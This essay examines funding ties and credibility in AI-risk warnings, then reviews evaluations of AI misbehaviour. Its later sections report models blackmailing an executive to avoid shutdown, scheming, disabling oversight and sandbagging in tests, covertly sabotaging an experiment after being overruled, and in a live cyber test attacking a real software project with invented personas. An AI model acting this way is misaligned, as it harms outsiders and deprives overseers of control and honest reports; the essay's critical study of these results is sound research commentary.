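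Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Many risk organisations argue, for example, that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. A reader can look for a flaw in this argument without knowing who employs the person making it. If engineers could build a capable machine that doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider being switched off, the argument would be weaker, whether or not Dustin Moskovitz owns shares in Anthropic.

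*Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, a newsletter essay, discusses an open letter in which more than 150 philosophers asked journals to make authors disclose ties to the AI industry. Its author agrees that money cannot make a sound argument unsound. But a philosopher with ties might discuss weak objections at length, dismiss strong ones in a few sentences, or neglect an awkward question, and readers would not see those choices. A funder can also skew a whole literature without corrupting anyone, by paying for accurate work on convenient questions. The view that work should be judged on its evidence is therefore easier to defend for a single argument than for a body of research.

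### Arguments older than the money

The main arguments for the danger existed long before anyone gave grants for them. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing expected machines to surpass human thinking and eventually take control. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control systems, warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. In 1965, half a century before Open Philanthropy first funded MIRI, the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, and said this would serve people only if the machines were docile enough to stay under control.

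This history shows that donors didn't invent the fear, but it doesn't show that the fear is justified. Money might still explain why these old arguments now get so much attention.

Early experts also doubted the arguments. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the panel's finding of "overall skepticism" about such an explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The panel met before most of the funding for AI safety arrived, so today's donors had as little influence on its doubts as on Good's worries. But its members had a professional interest in the reputation of AI research, and they had not seen the systems that later changed many researchers' minds.

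### Hinton and Bengio

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most modern AI, left Google and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. He had thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, had signed the pause letter that March. Neither man needed a job at a risk organisation, and both had reason to hope that their life's work was harmless. They also changed their minds, which would be much harder for an institute founded to fight a danger.

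Hinton's and Bengio's warnings are good evidence that intelligent people can come to fear AI without being paid to, but weaker evidence about how large the danger is. The two have been colleagues for decades and have heard many of the same arguments, so their views are not fully independent. LeCun, who knows the technology as well as they do, dismissed the danger, though he worked for Meta at the time.

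In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer AI. Its funders include Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. This gives no reason to doubt his sincerity, but anyone looking for a warning without ties to these donors should cite his statements from 2023, before LawZero existed.

### The interests of sceptics

People who dismiss the risk have interests too. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, sorted sceptics into several types, including people who know only weak versions of the arguments, AI researchers with no expertise in safety, and people with a conflict of interest. He argued that people whose careers, reputations and stock options depend on AI will find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe, and compared them to the tobacco and oil companies that denied the harm they caused. He also mentioned a paper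 on how someone might deliberately design a malevolent AI, and wrote that some senior researchers had contacted its authors because they worried about the effect on funding for AI research.

Rejecting a sceptic's doubts because the sceptic holds stock options commits the genetic fallacy, just as rejecting a warning because of Moskovitz's shares does. Yampolskiy, who also has a stake, defines denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. His evidence for that consensus comes largely from the AI safety community and open letters. People who choose to work on AI safety mostly think AI is dangerous already, so their agreement is a poor standard for judging whether doubt is warranted.

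Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) were more even-handed in another survey called *AI Risk Skepticism*. They declined to judge whether any sceptic had a hidden agenda, and suggested that readers ask why people on both sides might push an otherwise weak argument. They also denied that AI safety could be a significant scheme to collect money, arguing that humanity would be better off if safety turned out to be easy and all the researchers lost their jobs. But a benefit to humanity doesn't remove the researchers' own interest in keeping their jobs.

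Academic critics of AI have interests too. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* points out that journals are more likely to publish articles that criticise AI than articles that praise it, and that chatbots have made professors' jobs harder. If everyone has an interest, naming one side's interests doesn't show who is right. But interests differ in size and direction, and a reader who cannot examine the evidence needs some way to take them into account.

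### How much a warning should change a reader's mind

When an evaluator says that an unreleased AI model is dangerous, most readers cannot test the model, so the advice from defenders of this view to look at the evidence does not help them. They have only the evaluator's testimony, and its value depends on how often the evaluator would give the same warning about a safe model.

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a warning should change a reader's estimate of the danger. Suppose a reader starts with a 20 percent chance that the model is dangerous. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. If a disinterested evaluator warns about 80 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones, it gives 160 correct warnings and 80 false alarms. Since 160 of the 240 warnings are correct, a warning raises the chance of danger from 20 to 67 percent.

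If 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, an evaluator that gains from alarm might warn about 90 percent of the dangerous models and 60 percent of the safe ones. It would give 180 correct warnings and 480 false alarms, so a warning would raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 percent to only 27 percent. A source that loses by warning, such as a company that would have to withdraw its own product, might warn about 40 percent of the dangerous models and 2 percent of the safe ones. It would give 80 correct warnings and 16 false alarms, so a warning would raise the chance to 83 percent.

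These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured such rates for any AI risk organisation. If *a* is the share of dangerous models that the source warns about and *b* is the share of safe ones, the general formula is:

chance of danger after a warning = 0.2*a* / (0.2*a* + 0.8*b*)

The result depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 8 for the disinterested source, 1.5 for the one that gains from alarm and 20 for the one that loses from it. This last source misses most of the dangerous models, but its warnings are the most convincing because it rarely gives a false alarm.

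The same method shows what to make of a source that examines a model and gives no warning:

| Source | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 67% | 5% |
| Gains from alarm | 27% | 6% |
| Loses by warning | 83% | 13% |

Silence from an organisation that gains from alarm is almost as reassuring as silence from a disinterested one. A company's silence about its own model is much less reassuring. If donations and friendships make risk organisations reluctant to criticise AI companies, the criticisms they do make deserve extra weight and their silence deserves less.

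The table also shows why people argue about whether alarm is good for business. A warning from Anthropic belongs in the middle row if fear sells AI, and in the bottom row if fear drives away customers and brings regulation. Costly acts such as delaying a model help readers decide which row fits. An organisation may also belong in different rows for different statements. For example, a charity that hopes for money from Anthropic's founders could gain by warning about AI in general and lose by warning about Anthropic's latest model.

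A reader can abuse this method by picking rates that support the conclusion they already hold. The method also matters less as evidence becomes public. If independent researchers rerun a test and get the same result, we can mostly ignore the interests of whoever ran it first, and the defenders are right that the warning should be judged on its evidence.

### Why three warnings may count as one

Suppose three disinterested evaluators test a model separately and all warn about it. With the rates above, all three would warn about 51 percent of dangerous models (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) but only 0.1 percent of safe ones. Their agreement raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 20 percent to more than 99 percent.

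Now suppose that the three evaluators share a donor, and that in half of all cases they follow a shared judgement, perhaps because the donor paid for a test that they all use. In the other half they judge separately. All three would then warn about 66 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of safe ones, and their agreement would raise the chance of danger only to 76 percent. If they always followed the shared judgement, three warnings would provide no more evidence than one, and the chance would stay at 67 percent.

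A donor who merely selects people who already agree, as in the network argument, can still weaken the evidence. Suppose 100 honest research groups each study the same safe model, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is dangerous. About ten will do so. If a worried donor pays three of those ten to publicise their findings, the public will hear three sincere and independent warnings about a safe model. The donor could find three worried groups just as easily if the model were dangerous, so the warnings would be almost no evidence of whether it is. To interpret them, we would need to know how many other groups had studied the model and were not worried. Donors who oppose regulation can choose from the other ninety in the same way.

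Still, a shared donor doesn't always make warnings redundant. Two groups with the same funder may use different methods and check each other's work. Groups can also make the same mistake without sharing a funder, if they have read the same papers. Comparing how groups reached their conclusions is therefore a better guide to their independence than counting their donors.

### How people respond to disclosed interests

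Bayes' rule describes what readers should do with a disclosed interest. Experiments show that they often do something else.

Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published one of the best-known studies on this question in 2012, and Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones* describes it in detail. They invited 503 American doctors to read short summaries of trials of three drugs that the doctors knew were invented, and 269 took part. The researchers varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (a public funder) or nobody as the funder. This made 27 versions, and each doctor read three.

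The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but they also marked down trials with company funding, however rigorous the design. The odds that they would rate a trial as highly rigorous were 37 percent lower if the summary disclosed company money than if it named no funder. A drop of that size would, for example, reduce the share of doctors giving a high rating from 50 percent to about 39 percent. The odds that they would be willing to prescribe the drug were 32 percent lower. The effects were larger when company-funded trials were compared with publicly funded ones.

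Kesselheim's team thought the doctors might be too suspicious. They argued that a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigour, which is the same defence risk organisations make. They also worried that useful drugs would reach patients late. They cited a large, well-designed trial that many readers of a leading journal had refused to act on, partly because a company had paid for it.

Others took the doctors' side, as the title of NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) suggests. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains why suspicion can be rational even when a trial looks rigorous. Readers cannot see whether a company withheld data, left bad results unpublished or hired a ghostwriter. If these problems are more common in company trials, a careful reader should trust those trials less, though it is hard to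 say by how much. This reasoning seems right, and it also applies to AI evaluations.

Later experiments did not find the same suspicion. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists read a summary of a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic drug and found the trial about as credible whether or not the summary disclosed company funding. Those who received visits from drug company representatives, or money from the companies, found it more credible than their colleagues did, so readers' own ties can matter as well as researchers'. A trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, also found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in the conclusions. Disclosure therefore does not reliably make readers more careful.

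### How disclosure can backfire

Disclosure can also change what the adviser says. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that it can make advice worse. Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned people, and they may also exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say.

Their main experiment used 147 students and six jars of coins, and is reported in full in Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Some students were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for guessing its value accurately. The others were advisers, who could examine the jar closely before suggesting a value to an estimator. Some advisers earned more if the estimator's guess was accurate. Others earned more if it was too high, and the researchers told only half of the estimators paired with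 these advisers about that incentive.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error of guesses | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Disclosure made advisers raise their suggestions by another $4, but the gap between advice and guesses grew by only about $2.50, so the estimators did not discount the advice enough. Their average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Individual guesses were further off than in either of the other groups.

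This design was flawed because students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people, used house prices, which participants could judge better. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds. Conflicted advisers still exaggerated in this more realistic task, suggesting an average of $236,137 when their conflict was not disclosed and $255,394 when it was. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested an average of about $204,500.

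The evidence that disclosure harms the people who receive advice is weaker. Sah's 2019 replication of *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that disclosure had little or no effect on recipients' accuracy or on how much they discounted the advice. Sah noted that the 2011 study had found much the same. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledged that laboratory experiments disagree, and argued that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain had his own earlier findings to defend, but the point is fair, since a real AI evaluator who discloses a donor's shares is probably giving sincere advice.

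Even an explicit warning may not be enough to make people ignore a number. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some learned that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Someone who hears that AI has a 20 percent chance of causing extinction may likewise keep their own estimate near 20 percent, even after learning who paid for the original figure.

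### Whom the public trusts about AI

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October about whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. University researchers were trusted most, and other trusted groups included international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. One in five people trusted nobody, rising to 30 percent among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects. Many worried people are therefore not taking their lead from a risk organisation they trust.

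In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute, the people who knew least about what AI can already do trusted company executives and engineers as much as researchers at universities or nonprofits. Those who knew most preferred university researchers, and about a quarter of them trusted no one. As a campaign group, the institute benefits from the survey's finding that most Americans want strict regulation. It benefits less obviously from the finding that a large share of worried people trust nobody.

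A university post is only a rough sign of independence. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute helped to create the field, and the donors behind risk organisations also fund academics. The survey had no question about whether people would trust a researcher less after learning who paid for the work.

Other surveys also show that Americans distrust AI companies. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports that 15 percent of the nearly 52,000 Americans Anthropic surveyed trusted AI companies to make key decisions, an unflattering result for an AI company to publish. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* reported that 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

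But distrust of the companies does not always extend to their money. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that 52 percent supported industry funding for AI research, while 46.5 percent supported federal funding. The questions covered AI research in general, and people might answer differently about a company paying for a safety test of its own product.

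A small study at Harvard suggests that people who know little about AI risk are the most open to persuasion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after a talk and two-sided conversation in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by MIRI's leaders. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

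These people chose to attend, and there was no comparison group. The newcomers may have changed their minds because the event introduced them to good arguments that the experts already knew. They may also have been less able to spot the weak points. Asking everyone to name the best objection to the book, before and after the event, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

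## Whether the danger scenarios reflect AI systems or their authors

A warning is harder to judge by its evidence when the people giving it also produced that evidence. Evaluators and AI companies write the tests in which models lie, cheat or blackmail. Forecasters who fear AI publish detailed stories about how it could escape human control, and companies then train models on internet text that includes such stories. Some of the danger may therefore come from the people who write these tests and stories rather than from the AI systems.

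### How a test sets up a temptation

In a test of this kind, the tester usually writes a goal for the model, a threat to that goal and a tempting way out. The model works as an agent, able to take actions such as sending emails, and it learns about the threat and the way out from documents the tester has planted.

Anthropic's blackmail experiments of 2025 are the best-known example. In the main scenario, Claude managed the email of a fictional company. It found messages showing that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. Claude then threatened to reveal the affair to his wife and superiors. Anthropic tested sixteen models, and Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of trials. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages in which Anthropic attributed this behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning"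 rather than confusion, and said it knew of no case in real use.

Apollo Research had followed a similar plan in late 2024 to test for scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. In one scenario, described in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), Apollo gave a model a goal such as making public transport more efficient and told it that nothing else mattered. The model then found information that its developers wanted something different and that it could disable a mechanism for overseeing it. In another, a model told to advance mathematics read that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the test questions correctly, and its score fell. Apollo concluded that five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were capable of scheming.

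Results like these are useful if nobody knew that a model could behave this way, but they give little idea of how often it will. The chance of blackmail in ordinary use is the chance that such a situation arises, multiplied by the chance that the model then chooses blackmail. The experiment measured only the second chance, because the testers created the situation every time. If one deployment in a million put a model in that position, a 96 percent blackmail rate would mean about one attempt per million deployments.

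### The comparison with talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. All twelve authors worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, which itself tests models, so they were criticising their own field.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The researchers, some of whom had raised their animals like children, collected such moments without working out how often they would happen by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist, had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. He eventually recorded every session and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. One 16-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated requests for an orange. Funders withdrew from the field after Terrace published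 his results.

Summerfield and colleagues thought that research on scheming also relied too much on anecdotes. In a famous example, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser.

Summerfield and colleagues also complained that many studies lacked a proper control condition. In one study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of its chess games against a strong program. They accepted this as cheating, but the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which could be poor play.

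The critics' best argument is that the story around a test can make a model's behaviour sound alarming. Suppose a model is told to solve as many problems as possible and is then told to shut itself down. If it sometimes carries on, people hear that AI resists being switched off. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way without alarming anyone. Researchers could run both versions to find out whether the shutdown matters. The critics also pointed out that Anthropic had admitted in its own supplementary material that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

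Most of these studies came from a small, overlapping group of authors who expect very powerful AI soon. Marius Hobbhahn and Mikita Balesni, for example, worked on both Apollo's scheming paper and an earlier one in which a model traded shares on an insider's tip and hid this from its manager. As with organisations that share a donor, several papers by the same few people are weaker evidence than the same number of independent findings.

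*Lessons from a Chimp* also answers objections that its authors expected from colleagues:

- One example is enough if the worst case is catastrophic. They replied that a single event cannot distinguish a lasting tendency from a fluke, just as one wrong line call doesn't show that a tennis player cheats.
- Models improve too fast for researchers to wait for every control. They conceded that quick reports are sometimes justified, but thought the field had gone too far in favour of speed.
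- The stakes justify accepting weak evidence. They replied that this encourages groupthink and damages the credibility of the whole field.
- A model that can scheme is dangerous even if it has no tendency to. They agreed that there is some risk, but thought it smaller because people can tell an obedient model what to do.

The answer to the last objection is too reassuring, because some people will tell an obedient model to do harm. The others are sound. None of them shows that models are safe. Summerfield and colleagues said they wanted better research because they took the risk seriously.

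Later tests addressed some of these criticisms. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran one scenario 20 times on each of 12 models and published all 240 transcripts. In the scenario, the model worked as a research agent in an AI lab, and the project's leader had overruled its objection to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Only one of the other eleven models acted covertly, and only once, though many of them interfered and told the team.

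These researchers were looking for failures, and they had adjusted the scenario mainly while testing Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warned that a low rate of misbehaviour might only mean that they had not found the version of the scenario most likely to cause it. The sample was also small, and a model that never misbehaved in 20 runs might still do so up to about 16 percent of the time. In 12 of its runs, Gemini raised the possibility that it was being tested, though it acted covertly about as often in the runs where it did not.

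Anthropic employed two of the authors, and the model with the worst results belongs to a competitor. The published transcripts reduce this concern because anyone can check them. They also help address part of the complaint about scripted tests. The authors supplied the situation and much of the pressure, but the models' responses varied widely. If the script alone had produced the sabotage, we would expect most models to have committed it.

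### The attack on a software project

In July 2026 a model attacked someone who was not part of any tester's scenario. AISI was testing how well seven models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, targeting real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports misconduct in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent, so the total overstates how widespread the problem was.

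In that run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said it had never seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

The testers created many of the conditions for the agents' misbehaviour. They left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. They didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it appear that the agent could not finish the task without exceeding its limits. The faulty prompt cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

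Mythos 5's apparent belief that the maintainer was a character in the exercise is a weak excuse, because its reasoning was inconsistent. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent concluded that GitHub, the website that hosted the project, was "genuinely real", yet it seems to have decided that the people on it were part of the test.

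*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, examined this excuse by replaying the incident. On long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary just before the attack, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about the maintainer.

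With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The result depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models clearly gave answers that conflicted with their conduct.

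Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, but human programmers who use such tools keep the same kind of file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They called this a form of "motivated reasoning", the same fault that *Lessons from a Chimp* had warned researchers about.

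The studies that *Lessons from a Chimp* criticised included one Järviniemi had co-written, which claimed that a model had deceived people spontaneously. The replay is more careful because it changes one kind of information at a time, counts the results and compares several models. It still relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their decisions.

To test whether the incident was a one-off, the same team ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. The other six models did so in 8 percent or fewer, and two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, never did. When Mythos 5 held back, the main reason recorded in its reasoning was a practical obstacle rather than the harm an attack would do, so it might attack more often if attacking were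 easier.

These scenarios were artificial too, and some models noticed. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its rate is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 suspected an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs. Newer Claude models behaved much better but suspected one far more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement. Anthropic has an interest in the first explanation because it sells the newer models. AISI's caution seems right, since nobody has yet tested those models in a setting they reliably believe is real.

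A dangerous model makes AISI's work look more important, but this incident also exposed AISI's mistakes, including a lack of dedicated real-time monitoring of the test. On balance, its account deserves more weight than a warning that did not reflect badly on it.

Anthropic found four similar incidents in its own records, in which Claude reached other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts that found no other case as serious. This suggests that such events are rare, though in most of those transcripts Claude probably had no chance to reach outside systems, and Claude did part of the checking.

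For the July attack, the testers gave the model a hard task and an open connection, with no filters, but they did not supply the victim, the plan or the invented people. Much more of the danger came from the model than in the blackmail experiments. The danger was also of a different kind, since AISI attributes the attack to Mythos 5 trying to complete its assigned task, and there is no sign that it was trying to avoid shutdown or pursue a hidden ambition.

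### The scenario *AI 2027*

The main threat in *AI 2027* is an AI system's hidden ambition. The scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional company whose AI systems gradually take over its research. One of them, Agent-4, secretly works to make its successor loyal to it instead of to the company. In one of the two endings, AI wipes out humanity.

*AI 2027* draws on existing trends, war games, expert comments and the experience of Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the project. In 2021 he wrote a forecast of the years up to 2026. OpenAI hired him a year later, and he left in 2024 after a public dispute. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who missed the forecast's date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". This praise is not independent, because Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also helped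 to write *AI 2027*, but the forecast is public, so readers can check it against what happened.

Donations and grants fund the project. The online wiki entry *AI Futures Project* mentions $80,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That links the authors indirectly to Tallinn's Anthropic shares, but the sum is small, and a story in which a leading AI company loses control of its product seems unlikely to raise the value of AI shares. The authors' reputations are probably a stronger interest, because people who are famous for a forecast have reason to believe it is coming true.

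AI Futures Project has at least checked its *AI 2027* scenario in public. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. If that pace stayed constant, an event the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen about 37 months after publication, in May 2028. This is only a rough guide, because the scenario expects progress to accelerate once AI does much of the research.

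AI Futures Project has also corrected one of its starting points. It now thinks it overestimated how much AI helped programmers in early 2025, because METR had not yet published its finding that AI tools could slow programmers down. It estimates that the benefit in late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of that year. One risk organisation's measurement therefore made another's forecast less alarming, which we would not expect if the field only amplified fear.

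Other parts of the forecast were too cautious. AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario, according to a reply published by Second Thoughts and apparently written by one of the authors. The authors have moved their expected dates in both directions since publishing the forecast, including slightly earlier in mid-2026.

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, complained that journalists had misreported its views. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the statement, the group was never confident that AI as capable as people would arrive in 2027. It could have avoided some of this confusion by leaving the year out of the title.

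A detailed story can seem more likely than it is. If a scenario needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80 percent chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is only about 11 percent. A reader who finds every step believable may therefore be far too sure of the ending. The authors chose a single path because readers can examine a concrete story more easily than a table of probabilities.

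Most of the predictions in *AI 2027* that its authors have been able to grade concern things like revenue, company valuations and the usefulness of AI for programming. These are a poor test of whether AI will deceive its makers to seize power. Events in 2026 resemble the scenario in some ways, since a model deceived strangers and Gemini secretly undermined an experiment in a simulation. But Mythos 5 was trying too hard to finish a job that people had given it, whereas the scenario's Agent-4 has long-term plans of its own. The authors supplied nearly all of the danger in the scenario. It is useful as a list of things to look for, but it adds no evidence that they will happen.

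### Whether stories teach models to misbehave

In 2026 researchers gave Claude the passage in *AI 2027* about Agent-4's successor and asked it to write a test question. In the question, a model must choose between making its successor loyal to the developers and secretly making it loyal to the model itself. A future model could also read the passage during training and learn from it how an AI is supposed to behave.

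A language model is first trained to predict text, much of it from the internet. When asked to act as an AI assistant, it draws on the text about AI assistants in its training data. If the assistants in that text mostly lie and resist shutdown, the model may do so too. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who had earlier co-written a mathematical paper on why optimal agents tend to seek power, described this possibility in 2025, and it has become known as self-fulfilling misalignment.

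Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four small models from scratch. They trained the first on ordinary internet text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds, which a filter found in about 9 percent of the data. They trained the third on ordinary text plus about 1 percent invented documents in which AI systems behaved badly, and the fourth on a similar mix in which AI systems behaved well.

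The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations. Some situations came from articles about AI safety and resembled those in the invented documents. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
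| Extra stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seemed to make the models worse, by 14 to 18 percentage points. But a model answering at random would choose the bad action half the time, so a rate of 45 percent is not far from guessing and does not indicate a settled preference for bad actions. Adding stories about AI behaving badly raised the rate by only 6 points, and had no effect on questions without matching documents. Stories about AI behaving well had a far larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions.

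Companies train models further before release to make them helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues put all four models through a similar process and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model then made the bad choice in 34 percent of cases, and the model trained on good stories did so in 9 percent. Oddly, the model trained on extra bad stories now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away later, though they also found that some ways of adding such text did lasting harm.

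These models were tiny by current standards, and choosing between two written options is easier than resisting temptation during a long task. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) returned to Anthropic's blackmail scenario with larger models. It concluded that the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it had not prepared the model to act as an agent. Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had read about AI, much of which was probably science fiction. In a related test, the model behaved worse when it had a name other than Claude.

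They then trained models on new fiction about AI systems that behave well, none of it specifically about blackmail. Training on such stories together with a large set of documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. This result does not show how much the stories contributed, but a smaller experiment with stories alone also reduced misconduct significantly.

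Other methods worked even better. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time across three tests that included blackmail. Training it on examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations only reduced the rate to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Kutasov and colleagues matched their best results with a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas.

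This is good evidence that what a model reads affects what it does, but weaker evidence that stories caused the original problem. A remedy can work without reversing the cause, as aspirin does for a headache. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as blaming text "that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This explanation suits Anthropic, since it shifts some of the blame to novelists. But Anthropic's researchers also admitted a gap in their safety training, and the company chose what text the model read.

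Nobody has measured how much of the effect comes from risk organisations' writing. The filter that Tice and colleagues used removed many kinds of text about AI, including science fiction, so the 14 to 18 points are the combined effect of all that text. Stories of murderous machines are also much older than the organisations. *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer HAL 9000 kills crew members, came out in 1968. *AI 2027* and similar writing may have made a small contribution, and that contribution could grow as more people retell such scenarios.

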